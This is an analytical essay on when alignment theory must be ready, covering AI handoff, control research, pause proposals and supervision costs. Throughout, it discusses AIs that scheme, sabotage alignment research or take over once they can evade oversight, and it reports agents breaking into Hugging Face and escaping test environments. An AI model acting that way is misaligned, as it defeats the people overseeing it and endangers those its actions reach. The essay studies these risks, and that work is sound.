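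Greenblatt and Stastny describe the extra effort of staying in the basin as a tax on progress. It could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on making AIs more capable. The AIs would need a large enough lead over rivals to make this effort, although they might also gain time by negotiating with competitors or persuading governments to act.

Greenblatt and Stastny think that, after a good start, the AIs would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This figure is a judgement with no calculation behind it. It leaves out most of what could go wrong earlier, because a good start already means that the AIs are not scheming. The roadmap assumes a responsible developer with a lead of one to twelve months, yet it says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its plan. The two views are compatible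 if a good start is hard to get. For example, if the chance of a good start were 40% and the chance of success after it were 90%, the plan would succeed 36% of the time, assuming that a bad start always ends in failure.

Greenblatt and Stastny say it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to enter and whether it is real. They are fairly confident that something like it exists, and worry more that it may be very hard to reach. If there is no basin, AIs could still do other work, but humans could not rely on them to make each later handoff safe. Humans would need another approach, such as computer emulations of human minds or a pause of several decades so that humans could do the research.

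### What theory owes by handoff

The people deciding on a handoff need to know whether the AIs' research is any good, whether those AIs' successors will be better, and whether success on work that humans can check will carry over to work they can't. Theory must therefore provide standards for judging conceptual research, an account of what makes delegation self-correcting, and tests of competence on work that nobody can check.

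Conceptual research is hard to judge because people disagree about it for so long. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Both men were honest, and people still could not tell who was right. If developers reward an AI for research that people in this position like, the AI may learn to appeal to their biases.

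Judges might not need to agree on the answers to have good standards. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers often agree on which arguments are good while disagreeing about the conclusions. Even with a proof, such as Thornley's theorem on shutdown, someone still has to decide whether the premises describe a real system. Standards for alignment research would be most useful for making that decision.

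Greenblatt and Stastny worry less about disagreement. They think AIs with judgement comparable to Rohin Shah's, Jared Kaplan's, Kokotajlo's or Soares's would probably be good enough, even though those four disagree enormously. Worse judgement within the range of reasonable experts might make the work five times slower. That slowdown is tolerable if mistakes only waste time. But Soares wants frontier AI development to stop, while Kaplan helps run a company that develops frontier AI. If Soares is right, AIs that shared Kaplan's judgement might build the next system when they should have refused.

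An account of self-correction would explain which faults an AI can find in its successors and which it will pass on. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of manipulation might teach that idea to its successor and then use it to check the successor, so more checking of that kind would not help. This could well happen, because Greenblatt and Stastny expect AIs to work out for themselves how concepts such as manipulation extend to superhuman systems, asking humans for advice where that helps. They also imagine up to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months, which at AI speed might amount to a decade or two of human time. The copies could all drift into the same delusion. A more diverse group of AIs might catch errors that copies of one model all miss, but we would need theory to determine what kind of diversity is enough.

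Researchers have made more concrete proposals for testing AIs on work that nobody can check. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest asking AIs to reproduce unpublished research from MIRI and from the Center on Long-Term Risk, another AI safety group. The AIs could not have seen the answers in training. A match would show that an AI can think like those researchers, but it would be weaker evidence that the AI can find the truth. The roadmap proposes giving an AI only the knowledge available in 2005 and asking it for ideas about AI strategy, which people could judge with hindsight. It also suggests having AIs design a rocket without any testing, then building the rocket to see whether it works.

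Another proposal is to weaken the supervision on purpose. Researchers would train an AI with poor evaluators on short tasks, check its work with better evaluators on longer ones, and measure how much the poor evaluators had overrated it. This could help distinguish an honest AI from one that predicts its evaluators' verdicts, the problem Friedl and colleagues described, because the two give different answers when the poor evaluators are wrong. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from tasks that the better evaluators can judge to tasks that nobody can judge, and they need theory to know when that is safe.

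Developers could also hold a long trial. If the AIs would have five months to work after handoff, a one-month trial at 50 times human speed would cover about four years of human work. But Greenblatt and Stastny think people would need many months or years to check the results of some conceptual projects. They also assume that developers have separately ruled out scheming.

Some developers may not wait for theory. A researcher on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defends a trial-and-error approach with about half a dozen safeguards, called bumpers, hoping that no model could get past all of them. He concedes that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. He also warns that developers who keep reusing the same tests will start to select for models that get around them. Theory would still be valuable here if it could establish how many times developers can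 reuse a test.

The list is much shorter than it would be for a full solution to aligning superintelligence. By handoff, theory has to cover AIs near the level of top human experts, for long enough to produce better successors. It does not have to settle what humanity should want, because Greenblatt and Stastny would keep the AIs corrigible and leave long-run questions about values to humans. A full solution would have to hold for systems far beyond any human's ability to check or correct. Anyone who had one could judge the AIs' proposals against it and would have less need for separate standards.

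Much of the list concerns evidence and judgement, which are not closely related to the mathematics of agents. Greenblatt and Stastny include agent foundations among their more speculative approaches, but they say only, in a single sentence, that understanding something related to it might help. Agent foundations could still contribute to the account of self-correction, since self-correction is a question about what one agent builds into another.

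### Which handoff sets the deadline

Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of AI programmes to trust AIs too early and hand over decisions too late. Superhuman AIs might control their own data centres and have permission to improve themselves, while humans slowed down useful work by insisting on approving it. He isn't confident in this forecast, and notes that such a period could make sense if the AIs were honest but had different long-term goals from ours. The roadmap similarly predicts that companies will scale past Min-H and Max-C too quickly, keep humans in the loop for too long, and hand off by default when humans can no longer follow events. Greenblatt and Larsen think a default handoff would probably be riskier than a planned one at a clear moment. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that companies may delay partly because handing over to AIs sounds more frightening than training a more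 powerful one.

The gap could be substantial, since Kokotajlo's two examples from *AI 2027* are ten months apart. Theory for detecting scheming and dishonesty has to meet the earlier date, because afterwards the AIs could prevent humans from correcting a mistake. The account of self-correction is also needed by then, because in the example of trust-handoff Agent-4 is already designing Agent-5.

At least a first version of the standards for judging conceptual research should exist before the trust-handoff, while human researchers still do enough of the work to know whether the standards are any good. If the AIs were honest but unwise, humans could still veto their plans and use their help to develop better standards before the decision-handoff, but humans may lose much of their ability to judge in the meantime. A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft points out that a president who bases every decision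 on an AI's briefings has already handed over a good deal. A reader of *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that people learn to judge difficult work by doing it. Once they only review it, their skill declines, and their reviews can still sound competent long after the skill is gone.

It may also be right to hand off trust before anyone can show that the AIs deserve it. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* who shares Greenblatt and Stastny's view of deference thinks this is plausible even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. If another month of work would cut the chance of scheming from 30% to 25% but raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by a rival by ten percentage points, waiting would probably do more harm than good. Theory could help with that choice by improving the estimates, even if it proved nothing about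 the AIs.

Theory can inform the choice only if someone knows there is a choice to make. If companies drift past the point where their AIs could take over, the deadline for most of this theory will pass without an announcement. Public debate about putting AIs in charge might begin months later, while humans are still approving decisions.

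## The latest deadline: before superintelligence

Theorists could miss both earlier deadlines and still be in time for superintelligence. People who set the deadline here expect developers to manage human-level systems with roughly their current methods. They think theory becomes indispensable only for much stronger systems, because people won't be able to judge those systems' work and may not survive a mistake.

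### Why present methods might fail

Developers align current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters mark a model's answers as good or bad, and further training makes the model give more answers like the ones they marked good. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) says this works pretty well for current models, but predicts that it will fail for superhuman ones because people cannot reliably supervise them. For example, a rater who can spot a rude reply could not judge a new computer design that would take a team of engineers ten years to understand.

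Monitoring has a similar limit. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that even optimists expect it to stop working at some point, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if an AI assistant points it out. They would have no way to tell a real warning from a false one. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for this to happen.

A failure at that stage might also be final. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* presents a thought experiment in which people must build a steam-powered vehicle correctly on the first try because any mistake will kill them. They can learn from earlier steam pumps, but they have never heard of brakes or steering.

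Fewer researchers now believe that there will be only one try at alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). It quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

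If he is right, the last system that people can contain will be only slightly weaker than the first one they can't, and most lessons should carry over. But an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even when its ability grows gradually. Christiano describes an AI that has learned to avoid penalties rather than to behave well. As long as developers can catch it and retrain it, it has a reason to behave. Once it could stop them from noticing, or from regaining control, the same motive would favour a takeover. Smooth progress is therefore most useful if researchers can recognise this motive in systems that cannot yet take over.

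### Wentworth's case against control research

AI control research looks for precautions that would prevent a catastrophe even if the AIs were scheming. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argued that this research mostly addresses the wrong systems.

He uses a simple two-phase model. In the first phase, a developer builds AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research. In the second, someone builds superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people have already solved technical problems that nobody now knows how to solve. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger lies in the second phase. Early AI therefore matters mainly for whether it helps solve those technical problems.

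In the scenario he considers typical, the early AI produces alignment research that looks right but is wrong. The developer relies on it, speeds up the AI's self-improvement and loses control of the resulting AI. The early AI never schemes, so even perfect precautions against scheming would not change the outcome.

Wentworth considers whether control research might still teach lessons that apply to superintelligence, but says control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to carry over. He also allows for many generations of AI between the two phases. The first generation would then have to help make the second both safe and useful for alignment research, the second would have to do the same for the third, and so on. Adding generations makes each step smaller, but someone still has to solve the hard problem by the end.

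This favours theory about much stronger systems over precautions for early ones. Some of that theory still can't wait until the second phase, because people will need it to recognise a wrong solution when an early AI proposes one.

### The two-phase calculation

A commenter on the essay liked the model and added numbers, supposing that the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first phase and 99% in the second. Humanity has to survive both phases, so its overall chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter then supposed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the first risk to 5%, and that a billion spent on alignment would cut the second to 98%.

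| Spending | Chance of surviving the first phase | Chance of surviving the second phase | Chance of surviving both | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 90% | 1% | 0.90% | – |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% | 0.05 |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% | 0.90 |
| $1 billion on each | 95% | 2% | 1.90% | 1.00 |

The commenter worked out the first three rows correctly, and the last follows from the same assumptions. Each cut roughly doubles the odds of survival, though the two differ greatly in percentage points. In the first phase the odds improve from 9 to 1 in favour to 19 to 1 in favour, and in the second from 99 to 1 against to 49 to 1 against. The commenter assumed that the two fields were about equally neglected and tractable, so a billion dollars would buy the same improvement in odds in either.

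From these figures the commenter concluded that both kinds of work deserve billions of dollars. Even the smaller gain, 0.05 percentage points, would save about four million lives on average in a world of eight billion people, at $250 per life. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable. A billion dollars spent on control adds 0.05 points by itself, but 0.10 points if someone has already spent a billion on alignment.

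The calculation does not refute Wentworth's view of priorities, however, since the money does 18 times as much good in alignment. If every further billion kept doubling the odds in its field, the next billion would always do more good in whichever phase humanity was less likely to survive, and alignment would get the first ten billion dollars before control got any. The calculation therefore supports funding both fields if there is enough money, and Wentworth's priorities if the budget is small. It would support putting control first only if the first phase were the more dangerous one.

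### The dispute over early scheming

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading advocate of control, replied that Wentworth had described control's main limitations reasonably well. But he found the essay very unconvincing as a case for giving control less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks it would be robustly good to stop scheming AIs from escaping or from sabotaging research on a massive scale. He didn't estimate the risk in detail, partly because that would require forecasting the development of powerful AI.

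If early AIs sabotage alignment research, they make the second phase more dangerous too. The commenter's calculation leaves this out because it assumes that control affects only the first phase. If control prevented the sabotage and so raised the chance of surviving the second phase from 1% to 1.1%, the overall chance of survival would be 1.045%, and the gain from control would be nearly three times the figure in the table. Another commenter suggested that control might instead reduce the chance of surviving the second phase, by preventing small disasters that would have frightened people into taking alignment seriously. People would then be worse prepared for an AI that could defeat the precautions.

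About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagree. He expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and he thinks Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had made a substantive case for his side.

### Aligning one generation at a time

In *PSA* (June 2026), Nguyen and Barnett pointed out that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligence. They listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now leads, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered individuals and probably Sequent, which had announced itself the day before. They wrote that most of the safety field works on other things, such as control, policy and tests of what models can do. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment. Their original title said that almost nobody was working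 on alignment at all, but they later replaced it because it was needlessly provocative.

The list is already slightly out of date. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (2026) that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment theory group, founded Sequent because they thought alignment was "not on track". Sequent has since changed its name to Resolution and received $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

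The first commenter on *PSA* objected that perhaps a few hundred people do direct alignment work, if one counts research on current models. The commenter said people invest in this research, much of which is incremental, partly because they hope to align slightly superhuman systems and continue from there, "building the plane as we fly it". Another commenter noted that "aligning superintelligence" can mean finding methods that work at any level of ability, or aligning only the earliest superintelligences. The second task might be much easier, and could be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors.

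*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, defends a similar plan. In the comments, its author discusses superintelligences that build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting a star's energy. People could not check that work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could, and an even weaker one would have trained that overseer. The chain starts with a system that humans have to align themselves. The author thinks this first system doesn't need to be much smarter than people, or do much more work than they can evaluate.

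On this view, there is a series of deadlines before superintelligence, one for each new generation of AI, and humans have to meet only the first without help. But each step must be very reliable. If a failure at any step were final, and each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole series would have about a 60% chance of success. With a 99% chance at each step, that would rise to about 90%.

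Wentworth describes much the same chain but is far more pessimistic about it. The plan works best if the difficulty is spread fairly evenly over the generations, and much less well if most of it falls on one step, as in a sharp left turn. Another commenter on *PSA*, unsure how far to believe the argument, suggested that current research might not prepare people for such a step. Researchers who want to align today's models will naturally choose the easiest methods, which may work only because the models are weak.

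The same discussion also covered whether people usually need theory before they can build something. One commenter argued that every major science since the 18th century had grown out of trial and error guided by a narrow understanding. Another cited general relativity as a counterexample, because Einstein worked out the theory largely from principles and most of the tests came later. A third imagined that experiments had been extremely expensive, and guessed that engineers with theory could still have built atomic bombs and stealth aircraft at 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have been enough without it.

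Canning is a more useful example. A commenter pointed out that people can discover how to preserve food in cans without knowing about germs, but they may not think of boiling the can on their first attempt. Theory helps people avoid some of these failures, which is convenient when the result would be a spoiled tin of meat and could be decisive when it would be a superintelligence that nobody can stop. The history of science therefore supports the incremental plan for systems whose failures people would survive, but it is much weaker evidence about systems whose failures they would not.

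### If the methods break down on the way

The first commenter on *PSA* thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss incremental work, but conceded "a real chance" that its methods would break down during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly accelerates its own development, and that they might never work very well anyway. The commenter thought machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists were all underrating more foundational work.

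Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20% to 30%, where breaking down means that people can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He calls this figure a guess, and nobody has a way to measure it. He doesn't regard the remaining 70% to 80% as safe, because developers might apply workable methods badly. One much more pessimistic reader thought no technique in current use had a chance of scaling further.

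A breakdown would end the series of small deadlines. People would need a fundamentally new approach before they could safely build the next system. Christiano expects they could delay that system by months or years to find one, but not by decades. He thinks even a four-year delay would be less likely than not after dramatic evidence of danger. In the meantime, emergencies would take up much of the attention that research needs, and AIs might still be poor at conceptual work.

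He therefore wants people to do as much of the thinking as possible in advance. He doubts they would learn much by waiting to see how the methods fail. An AI that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to earn a reward could already have the motive that would lead a stronger one to try to take over the US government. He also thinks his 2016 description of how powerful AI might work fits the AI of 2026 well. This is some evidence that theorists can prepare for systems that do not exist yet, though it is only one forecast and he is assessing it himself.

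ARC's research is an example of this kind of preparation. ARC aims to explain mechanically how a neural network's calculations produce its behaviour, and to use the explanation to predict what the network would do in situations that developers cannot test. Developers could then train it to behave well in those situations too. The plan requires that such explanations exist, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also requires that finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

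Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of eliminating a 20% risk would reduce it by two percentage points on average. His estimate is a fifth of that, which allows for the possibility that success would remove only part of the risk, or that others would succeed without ARC's early work. Another commenter doubted that explanations of this kind would be enough even if ARC found them. A complete account of how an AI works would not be enough to determine which of its actions people wanted, because that also depends on the people and their circumstances.

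### Stopping to finish the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that present methods will fail, but they reject the plan of building stronger systems and improving the methods along the way. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity could in principle build an aligned superintelligence if it had a much deeper understanding and different formal tools. They think the way companies now train AI is a dead end for alignment, however good it is at making AI more capable.

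Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody needs stronger AI to continue alignment research. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and researchers still don't know exactly why. They say existing models give researchers enough to study for decades, so a company that built AI to study alignment can stop building stronger models now.

That is a good answer to anyone who says alignment researchers have run out of things to study. It is less clear how much decades of work on current models would help with superintelligence if those models come from a dead-end approach. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the work to teach researchers about intelligence in general, which is plausible, but Wentworth's doubts about lessons from early systems apply here too.

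MIRI is still campaigning for a halt. In *Announcing*, Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger (2026) asked MIRI's supporters in June 2026 to tell their political representatives that they wanted an international halt to frontier AI development. They quoted Anthropic's statement that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing that development so that alignment research could keep up. Supporting that option is a much weaker position than calling for a halt now.

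A halt would also have to be long. If Yudkowsky is right that making superhuman AI safe could take about 30 years, the four-year delay that Christiano thinks unlikely would cover less than a seventh of that time. Governments would have to keep a 30-year halt in force through several changes of leadership.

### A later date and a harder task

People who say that theory is needed only before superintelligence often mean both that theorists have longer and that they have to produce a more demanding theory than human-level AI or a handoff would require. A halt would delay superintelligence without making the theory any easier.

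Either claim can be true without the other. If there is a sharp left turn, superintelligence requires more of alignment theory than human-level AI does, but arrives at almost the same time. On the incremental view, superintelligence may come much later, but human theorists only have to prepare for the earliest steps.

The two claims also affect the lag argument in opposite ways. A distant superintelligence gives theorists more time, but the foundational work it requires is probably slower. Manheim's defence of theory relies on both claims. Suppose that a handoff is five years away and superintelligence is ten, and that theory for the handoff would take eight years while a full account of aligned superintelligence would take 30. Theory would then be three years late for the handoff and 20 years late for superintelligence.

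How much longer the harder theory takes depends partly on the standard it has to meet. Resolution says that people would ideally prove an approach to superintelligence safe before building anything with it. Its realistic goal is the much lower standard of having principled reasons to be confident before training begins. A lower standard could shorten the lag by years, but it would also raise the chance of a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards.

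## How controllable human-level systems could buy time

Alignment theorists could meet a deadline they expect to miss if someone postponed it. Governments could do that by halting AI development. A developer might do it alone by building AI that is capable enough to help with research but weak enough to contain, and then building nothing stronger for a while. Manheim had a similar idea when he guessed that oversight could keep human-level systems under control for a decade or two.

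### Where to stop

The plan depends on whether Min-H, the least capability that a handoff requires, is below Max-C, the most capability that humans can contain. In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, an AI exceeds Max-C when it can defeat the precautions, or when the precautions are too burdensome for the amount of useful work they allow. Max-C therefore depends partly on how much time the developer has, since slow supervision that is practical over years would be useless to a developer with only weeks.

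If Min-H is lower than Max-C, AI between those two levels could do the research but could not cause a catastrophe. A developer gains little time from this range if it passes straight through. Suppose AI would normally take four months to improve from Min-H to Max-C. A developer that keeps going gets four months of help from AIs it can contain, while one that stops at Min-H gets their help for as long as it can wait. The pause delays both the handoff and superintelligence. During it, the AIs work on alignment under supervision, and humans test whether the AIs deserve more trust.

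The window is the period when AI is capable enough to help with alignment research and still controllable. It opens before Min-H, because AI can help with research before it can do all of it. Greenblatt and Larsen would still wait until Min-H to pause, since pausing earlier would use up the developer's lead while AI is less helpful. They don't think going past Min-H would usually be worth it. Humans have to understand the AIs' research well enough to check it, so smarter AIs would mostly spend more time waiting for humans.

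A pause at Min-H does nothing about the deadline in the design argument, because by then the developer has already trained the human-level system.

### If control fails first

Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be above Min-H, but they aren't sure. Nobody knows how capable an AI at Min-H would be. Larsen's 80% range for how much such an AI would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times, and an AI at the top of that range would presumably be much harder to contain. The top of the range is more likely if AIs stay poor at conceptual research.

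Suppose control fails at 80 on some scale of general capability, and a handoff becomes workable only at 100. A developer that stops at 80 has AIs that can write code and run experiments, but humans still have to do much of the conceptual work at human speed. The pause gives human theorists more time but doesn't lead to a handoff.

A developer that continues from 80 to 100 relies throughout on AIs that could take over if they wanted to. In Kokotajlo's terms, it hands off trust at 80, although the AIs won't be fit to make the decisions until 100. The theory for judging whether the AIs are trustworthy would therefore have to be ready by 80.

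Developers could try to change the order of Max-C and Min-H. Better precautions would raise Max-C, and training aimed specifically at conceptual research would lower Min-H. Developers could also use the AIs they can still control to look for an alternative to handoff, such as emulating human brains on computers so that people could think at AI speed. The roadmap's guess, with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort once AI was fairly powerful. It would be almost hopeless for a company with a lead of only months.

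A developer in a hurry may keep going anyway. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company with a short lead would probably minimise overall risk by accepting some danger of losing control early on, because an early stop would leave it less time to prepare the handoff. They also mention a more desperate option, in which the company gives up on control before Min-H and hopes that its AIs are not scheming.

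### Four conditions for a useful pause

Even if the thresholds are in the right order, a pause helps alignment theory only if four conditions hold:

1. The systems stay controllable.
2. The developer stops making them more capable.
3. Rivals do not overtake it.
4. The time goes to alignment.

*We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticises plans with this structure. It counts eight conditions in Google's safety plan of April 2025 and points out that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each of the four conditions above had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be 41%. They are not independent, though, because an agreement between governments that made one developer stop would probably make its rivals stop too. If the second and third conditions always held or failed together, the chance would rise to 51%.

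### Whether the systems stay controllable

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for METR, 2026) examines how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is evidence that control is imperfect even at a leading developer. Axios concludes in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

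The break-in was not a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that those agents were uncontrollable. But a system at Min-H would be more capable than those agents, so a developer that plans to stop there will need better precautions than OpenAI had that summer.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published on how it supervises its own agents. The company looked at more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Its monitoring systems blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic says individual agents rarely misbehave, but a bad decision could have greater consequences as the company automates more of its work. The figures are mildly reassuring about ordinary misbehaviour. They don't show how many bad decisions the monitors missed, and a scheming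 AI might need to get only a few past them.

### Whether the developer stops

Anthropic has come closest to promising a pause. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, it says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, it also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

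In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each player has a reason not to. On this account, a company's willingness to stop depends mostly on what it expects its rivals to do.

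The companies have not slowed down. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). During the review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

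This is weaker evidence against the second condition than it seems, because the roadmap also has a responsible company move quickly until Min-H and use up its lead there. A company that sincerely intended to stop might therefore behave much like one that didn't, so outsiders have to rely on the company's record. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

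### Whether rivals overtake

A developer can't use its whole lead for the pause, because it has to save some for the AIs to use after the handoff, perhaps the one month that Greenblatt and Stastny guess. If it saves one month, a three-month lead allows a two-month pause, and a one-month lead allows no pause unless the AIs find a way to buy more time.

However, a lead may last longer than it appears to. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that Chinese AI progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If rivals advance mainly by copying the leader, they will have less to copy once it stops. But they could also steal the model the leader has paused on, which might eliminate the lead overnight.

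Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that lets rivals overtake it, puts everything into safety research, and gives the results to whichever company carries out the handoff. This would remove the need for the third condition, but they doubt that chief executives would agree to it. The company receiving the research might also fail to use it properly.

### Whether the time goes to alignment

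Several AI companies and safety researchers plan to use human-level AI to align its successors. One critic doubts that companies would use it that way. AI companies already employ plenty of human researchers, and most of them work on making AI more capable. The critic asks why, if it makes sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, companies don't put most of their people on it now. The next company will probably be only a few months behind, so the leader will have the same excuse for pressing ahead that it has today.

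Companies could answer that present models are not dangerous enough to justify the change, but human-level ones will be. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies were already behaving cautiously. Anthropic's figures give some idea of how large the change would have to be. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, the company devoted 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety.

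A commenter on the critic's essay replied that a small share of a company's resources might still be enough. If a company always devotes 5% to alignment, that 5% will produce far more research once the company has human-level AI than it does now. Alignment work might even speed up more than capabilities work, because a shortage of computing power would hold it back less.

This is a fair reply if the company never stops, since alignment then only has to keep pace with capabilities. But a pause is useful because it lets alignment catch up, and how far it catches up depends heavily on the share of computing power it gets. Two months of work at 60% of a company's computing power would equal 20 months at 6%. A company that had really stopped scaling would find it easier to raise the share, because it would have fewer other uses for its AIs. But it could still use them to work on new products,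 or on algorithms that would make its next model much more capable as soon as the pause ended.

### Months under Plan C, years under Plan A

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked the situations developers might face by how much effort goes into reducing the risk. He estimated a 7% chance of AI takeover under Plan A, which has the most effort, and 75% under Plan E, which has almost none. The roadmap, with its lead of one to twelve months, is mainly for Plan C.

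*AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted, so they gain ten years.

The pause itself is shorter, at about five years going by the dates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In that plan, the two governments set a shared limit on AI capability and raise it together from the early 2030s. They stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AIs at that level work on alignment during the pause. Around 2040, once the governments are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they hand over ultimate control of things like nuclear weapons. The essay also says at one point that this stage would last about ten years, which doesn't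 fit the handover date.

| | Plan C | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | One responsible company | All major developers, under a US-China agreement |
| Time at stake | A lead of 1 to 12 months, some of which the AIs need after the handoff | A 10-year delay to superintelligence, including a pause of about 5 years |
| What could cut the pause short | Rivals catching up | The agreement collapsing |
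| How its supporters rate the danger | A takeover is arguably the most likely outcome | Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% |

The agreement would meet two conditions at once, because it would stop the leading company and its rivals together. Plan A also depends on the first condition, since its safety rests mainly on control while the AIs are at human level. The greatest doubt is whether Plan A will happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote the scenario put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will take over all AI research by the end of 2028, so governments may have little time to negotiate.

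Plan A's rules would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but the pause might not survive politically. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The agreement would also have to cope with cheating. AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project that used the other 1.5% would probably need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

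If the agreement collapsed, theorists could end up with less time than if it had never existed. Companies would have kept building data centres during the pause, so they might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo proposes that governments destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down, but they might find this hard to do when they trust each other least.

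After AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter on the scenario warned that if researchers can still publish freely, they might discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, much as Byrnes expects. Limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. Another commenter thought this unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power.

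Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. One author was open to stricter limits on publication if the political will existed, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A third commenter favoured heavy restrictions on chip supply, and thought these alone would often buy 15 to 30 years.

### The cost of supervision

A pause of a given length is more useful if the AIs can get more done in it. A 2026 analysis of Greenblatt's proposals considers a company whose rival is three months from an intelligence explosion. To deal with this safely, the company might need breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy that would take humans 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long as it has.

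According to the analysis, unsupervised AIs could work this fast if their conceptual reasoning were as good as a human expert's. They might think 50 times faster than people. Using 100,000 AIs instead of 1,000 human researchers might multiply the speed of research by another 10 to 20, and working around the clock would triple it again. Together these would make research 1,500 to 3,000 times faster, so the AIs could still finish in time even if some of the estimates were too high.

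Supervision would remove most of this gain. To check conceptual research, people have to read it, learn any new techniques and develop the intuitions needed to judge it, which is roughly as hard as doing the research. Suppose AIs do a job *s* times as fast as humans, and humans then check it in a fraction *f* of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. The whole process is faster than human research by a factor of

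speed-up = 1 / (1/*s* + *f*)

If *s* is 500 and nobody checks anything, the speed-up is 500. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the speed-up falls to just under 10. Making the AIs ten times faster would then hardly help, because checking already takes up almost all the time. A hundredfold speed-up would require people to check the work in less than 1% of the time they would have needed to do it. The analysis's guess is that even with AI help, supervised research might reach a tenfold speed-up but not a hundredfold one.

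| Time available | Research done with a tenfold speed-up | Research done with a 500-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 125 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 500 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 2,500 years |

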